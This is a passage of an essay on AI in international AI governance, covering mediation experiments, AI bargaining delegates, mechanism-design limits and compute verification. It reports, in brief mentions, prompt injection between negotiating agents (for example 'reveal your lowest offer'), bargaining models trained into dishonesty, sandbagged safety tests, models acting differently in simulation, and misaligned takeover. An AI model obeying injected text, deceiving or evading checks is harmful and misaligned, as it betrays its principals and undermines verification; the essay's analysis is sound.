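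AI assistance could make the most difference in checking compliance. Mowshowitz says that companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property. An AI inspector might ease this conflict between access and secrecy by examining a company's records and reporting only whether the company had kept its promise, if both the company and its rivals could trust the inspector.

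The incentives to stay out and the difficulty of making promises binding are mostly political problems. A drafting tool can't pass a law through Congress or exempt companies from competition law. AI assistance also doesn't change the reward for staying out, which the Montreal Protocol's negotiators addressed with trade restrictions. Members of an AI treaty could similarly sell advanced chips only to one another. Current American chip controls make it harder for China to compete, but they give it no reason to sign a treaty because nobody has publicly offered to lift them if China accepts limits on AI. The threat of withholding chips may also be weakening, since Bessent says China has ordered few of the best chips it is still allowed to buy and is trying to build its own.

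Public reports on the accord and the US–China talks describe no AI mediator, delegate or monitor, and there are few documented uses of AI in other international negotiations. Officials may well use chatbots privately to summarise papers or draft clauses. But events in 2026 don't show whether AI can help states reach an agreement they would otherwise have missed.

The talks suggest that trust matters as well as incentives. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said that the two governments may want to start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, and build trust from there. Building trust would help in a trust dilemma but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

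### Is racing rational for a state?

Which of these games the states are in depends on what they would gain by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum trace the case for racing to four assumptions: that developers can build artificial general intelligence soon, that a state that controls it while its rivals don't will be able to dominate them, that it matters enormously which state that is, and that a rival is already racing or probably will. If all four are true, a state that holds back risks being dominated permanently, and its restraint may not stop the dangerous technology from being built.

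Supporters of racing add that it may help safety research, because researchers learn more from studying powerful systems than weak ones, and powerful systems can do some of the research themselves. If slowing down AI also slows down alignment, a delay improves safety less than it seems to. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He believes they can learn a great deal from today's models, so it is now worth slowing down to study them.

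Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing shortens the time available at every stage. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Of the five routes to catastrophe they list, alignment deals directly with only one, in which a misaligned system seizes power. The others include a dictator's use of an obedient system and a preventive war by a state that fears losing the race. Preventing these takes laws and treaties, which people can't speed up as easily as software.

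With these dangers included, each side's payoff when both race falls from 2 to 1. The race is then worse for both sides, but the prisoner's dilemma remains because racing alone still has a higher payoff than mutual restraint.

Their doubts about the prize therefore matter more to the argument. To dominate its rivals, a state might need to be many generations of AI ahead, rather than one. Such a lead would be hard to keep, because spies could steal the model and a desperate rival could sabotage or bomb the data centres. If the prize is small enough, the race becomes a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a state can influence its rival's choice.

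Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a race led by the US government with an internationally coordinated halt. They rate the race as high-risk for loss of control, war and the lasting entrenchment of bad values or institutions. They rate the halt as low-risk for loss of control and war, and medium-risk for entrenchment. These ratings are judgements based on their view that superintelligence built soon would probably escape human control. Someone who thinks alignment is easier would rate the race as less risky. Barnett and Scher suggest that states first build an "off switch" (the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere) and decide later whether to use it. A government that isn't ready to halt development could still agree to this, though it would have to accept monitoring in the meantime.

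Amodei wants the United States to slow down while keeping its lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports chip restrictions and stronger protection against model theft for that purpose. A larger lead gives American companies more time to be careful, but it is harder to get China to agree to a plan that keeps it behind, as the reaction in the *Global Times* showed.

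These disagreements weaken the claim that the whole problem is incentives and not analysis. Unlike the countries in Barrett's model, which know exactly what they would gain by staying out, governments don't know what they would gain by winning an AI race, or how likely they are to lose control of what they build. If better forecasts convinced both Washington and Beijing that the prize for racing alone was worth 2 and not 4, they would have a trust problem instead of a prisoner's dilemma. But Beijing has reason to be suspicious of an American AI system that advises it to slow down.

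## Can AI systems propose agreements and rules that people accept?

Researchers have tested whether people who disagree will accept a text or a rule that an AI system has written for them. Participants have included British adults, players of economic games, and Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known test is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). They built an AI mediator at Google DeepMind and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. A group of about five people spends roughly fifteen minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the system deals with each person in private.

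1. Each person writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model reads all the paragraphs and writes a set of candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's paragraph, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting votes in a ranked-choice election, and sends the best candidates to the group.
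5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and each writes a private critique of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements and runs the simulated election again. The participants rank the new statements, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The simulated election contributed most to the system's success, according to a follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). The essay also explains that the system counts rankings rather than strength of feeling because, if it added up scores, a participant could gain influence by pretending to hate every statement but one.

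The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Its statements were about twenty words longer on average, and people tended to rate longer statements more highly, but participants still agreed more with the machine's statements when the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, though no better at including the minority's view. The human mediators were amateurs, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the system would compare with a professional diplomat.

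The process also changed people's minds. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, so a group that splits four to one scores 60. This gap grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Agreement did not change among participants who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. But groups also seemed to converge when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from private mediation in general. The machine's main advantage would then be that it takes seconds and costs little.

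The drafting represented minorities fairly well. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29 per cent of members on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29 per cent. This weight rose to 36 per cent after the critiques. However, people's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The team also ran a virtual citizens' assembly in which 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, discussed nine questions over three weeks. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no experts, and the system cannot check facts, so a misinformed group could get a well-written but inaccurate statement. The researchers had also screened out questions that might provoke offensive comments, which would be hard to do in a dispute over a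 border.

Some critics object to making consensus the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas did not think people should deliberate for the sake of reaching consensus, so a system that rewards agreement may damage the kind of discussion he valued. One reply is that a group can endorse a statement of what its members still disagree about, which *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes as one form of common ground. The objection matters less for treaties, since states that negotiate one do want an agreed text. Blandness is a greater risk for them. The essay warns that a system that seeks approval from a large and varied group might produce short statements that say very little. Governments have already produced such a text without AI, in the "minimum guardrails" of November 2026.

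### Common ground during a war

Much of the work since 2024 has applied these methods in new settings instead of repeating the original experiment. The hardest was the war in Gaza. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe a process they ran between April and July 2024 with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups. More than 100 peacebuilders took part, including Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza.

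Each of the three communities held its own dialogue before all three held a joint one. Participants answered questions anonymously in their own languages and voted on a sample of one another's answers. Software estimated how they would have voted on the rest, then searched for answers with broad support, partly by ranking each answer by its support in the community that liked it least. For example, an answer that 95 per cent of Israelis and 40 per cent of Palestinians support would score 40. It would rank below one that 70 per cent of Israelis and 65 per cent of Palestinians support, which would score 65. This stops the larger side from winning by numbers alone. A model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series condensed the best answers into collective statements, human experts reviewed them, and the participants held a final vote.

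The process produced five statements to world leaders and five to residents of the region, each supported by at least 84 per cent of participants on every side. This is impressive in the middle of a war, but the participants work for peace, and such people are unusually willing to look for common ground. Konya and colleagues call their work a case study rather than research, and they had no comparison group without AI. It is also much easier to endorse a demand on world leaders than to accept an obligation oneself.

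The United Nations has run more than 60 dialogues on the same platform since 2020, including one that supported ceasefire negotiations in Libya. The dialogues give human mediators a quick picture of what a population will accept, which is a more limited role than drafting a ceasefire.

People may also object to AI mediation before seeing any of its work. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) discusses a study of how information about AI affects people's willingness to join a deliberation, and concludes that some groups are much less willing to accept it. The Habermas Machine's participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, but they had signed up for an online study and had nothing at stake.

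### Rules that win votes

An agreement often has to set out how the parties will divide what they produce together. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, trained an AI system to find a division rule that people would vote for.

The study used a four-player game. In the unequal versions, one player starts each round with ten coins and the others start with fewer, sometimes only two. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 per cent and is then divided among the players according to a rule. If the fund is divided equally, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4 of a coin, so each player does best by giving nothing while the others give.

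Suppose the rich player gives half of her ten coins, two poor players each give both of their coins, and the last gives nothing. The fund grows from 9 coins to 14.4. Under three familiar ideas of fairness, it would be divided as follows.

| Player | Has | Gives | Equal shares | By coins given | By fraction of wealth given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 10 | 5 | 3.6 | 8.0 | 2.88 |
| Poor A | 2 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 5.76 |
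| Poor B | 2 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 5.76 |
| Poor C | 2 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers first recorded how people played and voted under rules like these. They trained neural networks to imitate those people and used them as virtual players in as many games as they needed. Another network then tried ways of dividing the fund and learned which ones won the virtual players' votes. New human players tried the learned rule and a rival rule, and voted for the one they wanted to play under again. The researchers added these games to their data and repeated the cycle.

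The learned rule won a majority of votes against each of the three rules in the table. It also beat human referees who divided the fund by hand. It was most like the rule in the last column but stricter, because players got almost nothing back unless they gave about half of what they had. A poor player who gave generously did well, and a rich player who gave little did badly.

The three poorer players can outvote the rich one, which is one reason for caution. The system learned to win votes, and that goal does not protect a player who is always in the minority.

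*The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier project by Zheng, Trott and colleagues at Salesforce, set tax rates without voters. It simulated an economy in which workers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money. The workers differ in skill, and each learns by trial and error how to do best after tax. A planner learns which tax rates give the best result for productivity multiplied by equality. The best rates keep shifting because the workers change their behaviour when the rates change. Some workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes to reduce their tax.

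In simulation, the learned taxes scored 16 per cent higher than a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. When people played a simplified version of the game online, the learned taxes did only about as well as the formula. A rule can lose its advantage when real people replace simulated ones. Koster and colleagues reduced this risk by training their virtual players on human behaviour. They also let people judge the result, whereas the Salesforce researchers chose the goal themselves.

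Later work has developed both projects. Koster and colleagues (2025) trained another system to share out a resource that grows only if people give some of it back. The system learned to share generously when the resource was plentiful and to give less for a while to people who had returned little. The researchers studied this behaviour and wrote a simpler rule that they could explain, and players preferred it to the original. This seems a promising model for treaties, because parliaments are unlikely to ratify a rule that exists only as a neural network. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Karten and colleagues rebuilt the tax experiment with language models playing workers with realistic American incomes. Their planner also improved on Saez's formula, but again only in simulation.

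### Who gains when AI delegates bargain?

An AI delegate acts for one side, unlike the systems discussed so far, which serve a whole group. Companies have begun to use delegates for ordinary business. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan (2026).

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiating agents. The agents conducted about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job offer, and a later version of the study covers more than 180,000. Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached more deals. They also earned more points overall in the lease and job negotiations, which involved several issues. When agents did reach a deal, though, warm ones got less of its value and dominant ones got more.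 Human negotiators show a similar pattern. Some entrants also succeeded with prompt injection, which means planting text that the other agent treats as an instruction. For example, an AI delegate might obey the sentence "reveal your lowest offer" in a letter from the other side, which a human diplomat could ignore.

Every agent in the tournament ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the results don't show what happens when one side has a better model. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell for them, and the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs of the market, the company secretly gave some people Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The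 median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and in another run Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

The employees with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Employees rated the fairness of Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05, where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Instructions to bargain hard made no clear difference to prices. A small state with a weaker negotiating model might also fail to notice its disadvantage, especially since a treaty's value is harder to judge than a bicycle's.

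However, a stronger model does not always win. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew how much demand to expect, but the seller didn't. The weakest class of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for mid-level models and zero for the best models. Simple software that checks whether a contract is profitable could prevent most of these mistakes.

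Among one company's models, the better model usually got a larger share of the gains. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against the same seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent. Between companies, which company made the model mattered more than the model's rank. Alibaba's best Qwen model kept only 27 per cent when it sold to rivals' models. When both sides used models of the same make and level, buyers got an average of 70 per cent with Qwen, 50 per cent with Google's models and 40 per cent with OpenAI's. Nobody appears to have intended these tendencies, and a government that chose a model to negotiate for it by general test scores wouldn't see them.

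Patience had the largest influence on the division. Liang and Xu told each agent how much value it would lose with each round of delay, and this setting explained 90 per cent of the variation in shares that their design produced. The side that loses less by waiting gets more, as bargaining theory predicts. A state that fears it is losing a race would therefore get a worse deal, even with an excellent delegate.

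Other experiments have found that AI negotiators make poor use of their advantages. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models made similar extreme opening offers whether they had a strong alternative to a deal or none, and tended to concede more when their position was stronger. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents could mostly work out what the other side wanted but failed to use this to trade concessions over several rounds. These weaknesses limit how far one delegate can exploit another, but developers have an incentive to fix them.

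Training AI delegates to bargain better could create new problems. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained language models to get better payoffs in bargaining, and they became stronger but less honest negotiators. When the buyer and seller were trained together, the outcome favoured the seller and the total benefit to both sides fell. A delegate that learns to serve its own principal better can therefore leave the two principals worse off in total. This supports Critch's doubt that good alignment would produce good bargaining.

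### A limit on every mediator

Each side may gain by misstating its limit, even to a neutral mediator, as in the earlier example of two developers discussing a pause. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no mediator can remove this problem completely.

Suppose a seller owns something that is worth *c* to her, and a buyer values it at *v*. Each knows only their own number, and each number is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. They should trade whenever *v* is greater than *c*, which happens half the time. If they always did, their combined gain would average 1/6, counting the cases with no trade as zero.

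Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can achieve this if both sides act in their own interest and can walk away, and no outsider puts in money. The result holds for any continuous distributions of costs and values whose ranges overlap, so that neither side can be sure in advance that a deal is worthwhile.

For example, a mediator might split the difference by asking each side for its limit and setting the price halfway between them. If the seller's limit *c* is 0.4 and the buyer's limit *v* is 0.6, two honest parties trade at 0.5. But a seller who claims a higher limit gets a better price whenever the deal still goes through, so she exaggerates, and the buyer understates for the same reason. In the standard equilibrium of this game, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the seller reports ⅔*c* + ¼ and the buyer reports ⅔*v* + 1/12. The seller therefore reports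 0.517 and the buyer 0.483, so the mediator finds no room for a deal, although one would have created a gain of 0.2.

With these strategies they trade only when the difference *d* = *v* − *c* is at least 1/4. Positive values of *d* have a probability density of 1 − *d*, so small differences are more common than large ones. The average gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure does better without a subsidy. The parties get 27/32, or about 84 per cent, of the possible gains. They miss 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals, but these are the ones with the least to gain.

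An outsider with money could solve the problem. Whenever *v* is greater than *c*, the mediator could charge the buyer *c* and pay the seller *v*. Neither side's report then affects its own price, so neither gains by lying. Each side receives the full gain from the trade, *v* − *c*, and the mediator has to cover the difference between the two prices, which is also *v* − *c*. This costs 1/6 on average, as much as the average total gain from trade. The money isn't wasted, because the parties keep it, but somebody has to be willing to provide it.

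More intelligence does not help the mediator here, because the obstacle is each side's incentive to mislead it. More capable delegates might even make things worse. The theorem assumes that both sides misreport as skilfully as possible, but real people often don't, either because they are honest out of habit or because they can't work out which lie would benefit them. A delegate that always calculates the most advantageous lie would move real bargaining closer to the theorem's pessimistic prediction. Delegates that refuse to lie would help only if their principals told them the truth and didn't replace them with less scrupulous ones.

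Repeated bargaining is one of several things that can soften the limit in practice. If the parties will bargain again and the facts eventually come out, a party that exaggerates today may not be believed next time. An AI mediator could keep a precise record of whose past statements turned out to be true. This works well for annual fishing quotas, but much less well if one agreement could permanently decide who leads in AI, because a party that expects no later rounds has no reason to protect its reputation.

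Settling many issues together can also reduce the loss that comes from parties misstating what they want. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) showed that this loss shrinks towards zero as the number of similar and independent issues grows. The method limits how many strong claims each party can make. Suppose a treaty has 40 clauses and each state may call only ten of them vital. A state that uses a claim on a clause it hardly cares about has one fewer for the clauses it does care about, so it does best to be roughly honest. Human negotiators would struggle to weigh 40 clauses against one another for dozens of states, but AI could do this well. The method fails if one issue, such as who is ahead in AI, matters more than all the others combined.

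Adding parties can make agreement easier or harder. In a market, as the number of buyers and sellers grows, each has less to gain from misstating the most they would pay or the least they would accept. A global agreement is more like a shared good that everyone enjoys whether or not they pay. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) showed that when every party can understate how much it wants such a good and can refuse to pay, the chance of funding it can fall towards zero as the number of parties grows. Hidden information is therefore an obstacle to large treaties, in addition to the incentive to stay out.

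### When every mediator runs on the same model

A human mediator who misunderstands a certain kind of dispute spoils a few negotiations. If most mediators run on one company's model and that model has the same flaw, all of those mediators will mishandle that kind of dispute.

Suppose an AI mediator overlooks a dangerous loophole in one draft out of ten, and two other mediators with the same error rate check its work. If their errors are independent, all three overlook the loophole in one draft out of a thousand. If all three are the same model and make the same mistakes, they still overlook it in one draft out of ten, and the extra checks make people more confident without catching any more loopholes.

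Bias also accumulates when many agreements use the same AI mediator. Human mediators lean in different directions, so their biases partly cancel out over hundreds of agreements. The buyer shares that Liang and Xu measured suggest that a model's bias may be consistent. A model that favoured exporters by two percentage points would do so in every trade agreement it mediated, and few people would notice the bias in any single one.

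Using models from several companies may not be a sufficient remedy. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user, stores what it learns, and can then join debates and write opinions while the user is away. The researchers measured how similar the opinions in a debate were, on a scale where 1 means the texts match almost completely in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from memory scored 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the specific topic scored 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same words, although almost all the agents had plenty of information about their users.

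Some users brought agents from outside the website, presumably running on a wider range of models. These agents' opinions scored 0.747, so they were no more varied. Low and colleagues suspect that language models in general default to similar views on such topics. The evidence is thin, because only 33 opinions followed a topic interview and nobody recorded which models the outside agents used. Similar opinions are also not necessarily wrong. But the finding suggests that three mediators from three different companies could share more errors than one would expect.

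Before relying on mediators, states could give several models the documents from past negotiations and check whether the models miss the same problems. Each state could also ask its own experts, or a delegate running on a different model, to check a mediator's draft for faults. A direct interview before every negotiation may also help, since it made opinions on Habermolt more varied.

### From citizens and players to states

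The participants in these studies mostly had no reason to lie. A person giving the Habermas Machine her opinion on the voting age gains nothing by misstating it, but a state's negotiators would study the system and adapt to it. They might notice, for example, that revised statements give dissenters more than their proportional weight, and harshly criticize a draft they privately find acceptable. Counting rankings makes crude exaggeration less useful, but it doesn't stop a party from misreporting its order of preference. Nobody has yet shown that the Habermas Machine's results hold when participants try to manipulate it.

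Koster's rule needed only a majority, and the rich player had to stay in the game when she lost the vote. A rich state that loses a vote can leave, so the AI system would have to search for a rule acceptable to every state that the others can't do without. Such a rule would probably redistribute less.

Data is also scarce. Koster and colleagues could watch many people play the same short game and use what they saw to build realistic virtual players. But there have been few major arms control treaties, each arose in different circumstances, and much of the record is secret. A simulated China would be mostly guesswork, and the AI Economist's results with real players show how guesses about behaviour can mislead.

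The methods are easier to apply within a country. A government has to persuade its own parliament and public to accept a treaty, and citizens deliberating about one are in much the same position as the people in the British experiments. A quick and cheap assembly could tell negotiators which concessions voters would tolerate. It could also help a government show the other side that it cannot concede more, which might make a deal easier or harder to reach.

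Drafting also carries over to diplomacy, because diplomats already work in a similar way. At Camp David in 1978, American mediators wrote a text, collected Israeli and Egyptian objections separately, and revised it, producing some 23 drafts in thirteen days. The United States also gave both countries large amounts of aid after they made peace, and was powerful enough for them to take its promises seriously. It supplied the outside money needed under Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which an AI mediator could do only if some government paid.

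## Can AI systems verify and enforce agreements between rivals?

Rivals that sign an agreement will each wonder whether the other is keeping it. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by walking through a data centre whether its machines are answering customers' questions or training a banned model. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which outlines a way for rival states to check one another's computing, argues that which rules the parties consider will depend largely on which ones they can verify.

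### What would inspectors have to check?

Suppose two states agree not to train any model with more than a certain amount of computation until an earlier version has passed tests for whether it helps people make biological weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sets out four things inspectors have to establish to check such a rule. Before they begin, each state declares, in confidence, which large groups of AI chips it has and what it used them for.

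1. The chips really did the declared work.
2. The declared work obeys the rules. Here, that means the model passed the tests before training continued.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no hidden data centres.

A state that wants to cheat needs to get past only one of these checks. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of violations on the first three and 30 per cent on the fourth, the state will build a hidden data centre, and inspectors will have a 30 per cent chance of catching it. Improving the other three checks wouldn't raise that chance.

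Baker and colleagues consider only work that takes thousands of high-end chips several months. This limit keeps inspectors away from universities and home computers, but may miss dangerous uses of smaller systems. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a dangerous training run will need fewer chips each year. Baker and colleagues therefore don't expect verification to hold back any particular capability forever. They see it as a way to give states time to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

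### Which methods work without AI?

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle cover all four checks, so a state that evaded one layer would still have to evade the others.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records that chips keep of their own work | Existing chips are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that pass between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
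| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements, compared with the declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

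None of these requires an AI inspector, though AI could help analyse the results. To check that a developer trained a model as declared, for example, inspectors can pick short segments of the training at random, run them again on chips they trust and compare the results. If the developer falsified 5 per cent of the segments, 60 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false segment. The developer might still find a way to fake a segment so that the repeat run matches, and preventing this is one of the open technical problems.

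Power meters can show whether the chips did more work than their owner declared. But a 5 per cent margin of error across 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000, which is enough to count as large-scale.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated how long various verification methods would take to prepare. They thought states could set up a chip registry, whistleblower protections and interviews in less than a year. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. New chips are easier to track than old ones, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced kinds.

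Scher and Thiergart expected chips that securely report their location to take at least two years. Such a chip would exchange signals with servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where it was. A quicker option is to attach a small secure processor to each existing chip, in a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimated that this would take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install.

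Security is a problem because the inspected state has physical access to the chips and may spend billions of dollars trying to bypass the checks. In a report cited by Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making the chip. In Baker and colleagues' example, replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

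States could avoid some of this expense by using separate monitoring equipment. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which neither side has to trust the other's chips. The system repeats its calculations and cross-checks the answers, while both sides physically monitor the equipment. Harack (2025) argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that investing in verification now would make later agreements cheaper and reduce security concerns. Unlike these approaches, whistleblowing and interviews need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work in a state that punishes people who talk to foreigners.

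### How would a confidential AI auditor work?

Some questions need judgement as well as measurement, such as whether a developer has deliberately trained a model to do badly on safety tests. A human inspector would have to see the developer's secrets to find out. Harack (2026) says in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or companies to expose such secrets.

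Roy Rinberg's *Auditor in a Box* describes a working prototype that Rinberg built with two collaborators. It runs a publicly available language model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that outsiders can't see into. The hardware produces a digital fingerprint of the program it is running, so both sides can confirm that it is running the program they agreed on. An audit under an agreement between two states could have five steps, each of which requires some trust.

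| Step | The inspected state must trust that | The other state must trust that |
|---|---|---|
| Both agree on the questions | No question is a cover for spying | The questions cover the likely ways of cheating |
| The inspected state supplies its data | Nobody outside the sealed hardware can read them | The data are genuine and complete |
| The model examines the data | The model doesn't secretly serve the rival | The model is competent, and nothing in the data can trick it |
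| Both receive a limited report | The report contains only the agreed answers | The report comes from the agreed program |
| The hardware deletes the data | No copy survives | Nobody will need the data to settle a dispute |

The report can be a single yes or no, which is one bit. Weekly reports would reveal at most 52 bits a year, far too few to steal a model or its code. But even a few bits can be valuable. A commenter on Rinberg's post imagined a model that falsely reports a violation whenever it sees that a developer has started using a particular secret technique. The developer would win its appeal, but its rival would have learned that the developer uses the technique.

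If both sides can download the model, each can examine it for hidden loyalties, but the inspected side can also practise on its copy until it finds text that reliably fools the model. If the model is secret, practising is much harder, but at least one side has to trust whoever built it. The same commenter suggested using five models from five countries and releasing only the majority's answer, so that at least three would have to collude. This would help less if the models shared blind spots, as AI mediators might.

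A larger problem is that sealed hardware can prove that the model examined certain records, but not that the records were complete. A developer could leave out the files that show a violation. Rinberg suggests that a human evaluator with broad access to a company should set up the automatic checks, then return periodically to confirm that they are still connected to the real systems and to look for new questions. This could work between a company and an outside auditor, but a state may be much less willing to give a rival's evaluator such access. A treaty would therefore still need chip counts and power meters to show that nothing was missing.

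The prototype can run example audits from start to finish on commercially available hardware. Rinberg thinks using it between the United States and China would require much more careful thought about hardware and software vulnerabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute has also used sealed hardware to test an AI model confidentially, in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that AI inspectors were one to four years away, and warned that the models would first have to become much harder to trick.

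### Why would most of the alarms be false?

Suppose an auditor examines 10,000 records, ten of which show violations. It detects 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of compliant records. It will flag about nine of the ten violations and about 100 of the 9,990 compliant records, so only about one in twelve of its alarms will be real. Violations are so rare that even a small error rate on compliant records produces more false alarms than real ones.

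A one-bit report on whether the auditor found any suspicious records would be useless in this case, because the answer would almost certainly be yes even for a state that had done nothing wrong. Reporting the number of alarms isn't much better. An innocent state would have 100 on average and the guilty state 109, but the number would typically vary by about ten either way by chance. For an innocent state to have a 99 per cent chance of a clean report on 10,000 records, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in a hundred to about one in a million.

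Somebody therefore has to check the alarms. A second auditor with the same error rates would confirm eight of the nine real violations and only one of the 100 false alarms, if its mistakes were independent of the first auditor's. Human specialists would make different mistakes from a model, but at half a day per record they would need about eleven working weeks, and they would see the secrets the AI auditor was supposed to protect.

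Rinberg's solution is to let parties appeal inside the sealed hardware. A party that the auditor wrongly flagged can usually produce evidence that explains the record, and the model can review it without showing it to anyone else. A public log lists each appeal and whether it succeeded, so others can see when a party appeals repeatedly, as it would if it kept altering its evidence slightly until something worked. Rinberg thinks a good appeals process would let the parties make the auditor more sensitive, since they could clear up false alarms afterwards. But a state might rather leave an alarm unresolved than explain a secret military project, even if only the model would see the explanation.

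Diplomats should respond to an alarm by first talking to the other government. A government that publicly accused its rival after every alarm would be wrong eleven times out of twelve, and a rival that really was cheating could plausibly dismiss the correct accusation as another mistake. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in steps: request an explanation, investigate the particular issue, demand more intrusive checks in that area, demand a temporary pause of the computers involved, and impose partial penalties. The parties should agree on these steps before the first alarm, when neither knows which of them will have to answer it.

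### Could programs make binding promises to each other?

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a way for two players to bind themselves to promises in advance, rather than have inspectors look for broken ones afterward. Each player submits a program to decide on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code before deciding.

Take the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, in which two developers get 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. Suppose developer A submits a program that holds back if the other program's code is identical to its own and races otherwise. If B submits the same program, both hold back and each gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program races and B gets at most 1. So when both submit this program, neither can gain by switching. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

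This rule works because B can't race without changing what A does. But it is fragile, since one extra space in B's code would break the match and start a race. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more flexible program. With a small probability, it holds back unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. Two programs can then cooperate even if their code differs.

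Neither version is easy to apply to neural networks. A large language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that its developer wants to keep secret, and two rivals are unlikely to run identical models. Even an expert who had all the numbers couldn't tell from them what the model would do in a crisis. A rival could test a copy in a simulation, but the model might behave differently if it could tell that it was in one. The rival would also need proof that the copy matched the system that would make the real decision.

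Tennenholtz's result also assumes that the program's decision is final, but a president can overrule the program, and a legislature can repeal the law that gave it authority. B's program might hold back while a secret laboratory in B's territory keeps racing.

### Alignment that a rival can check

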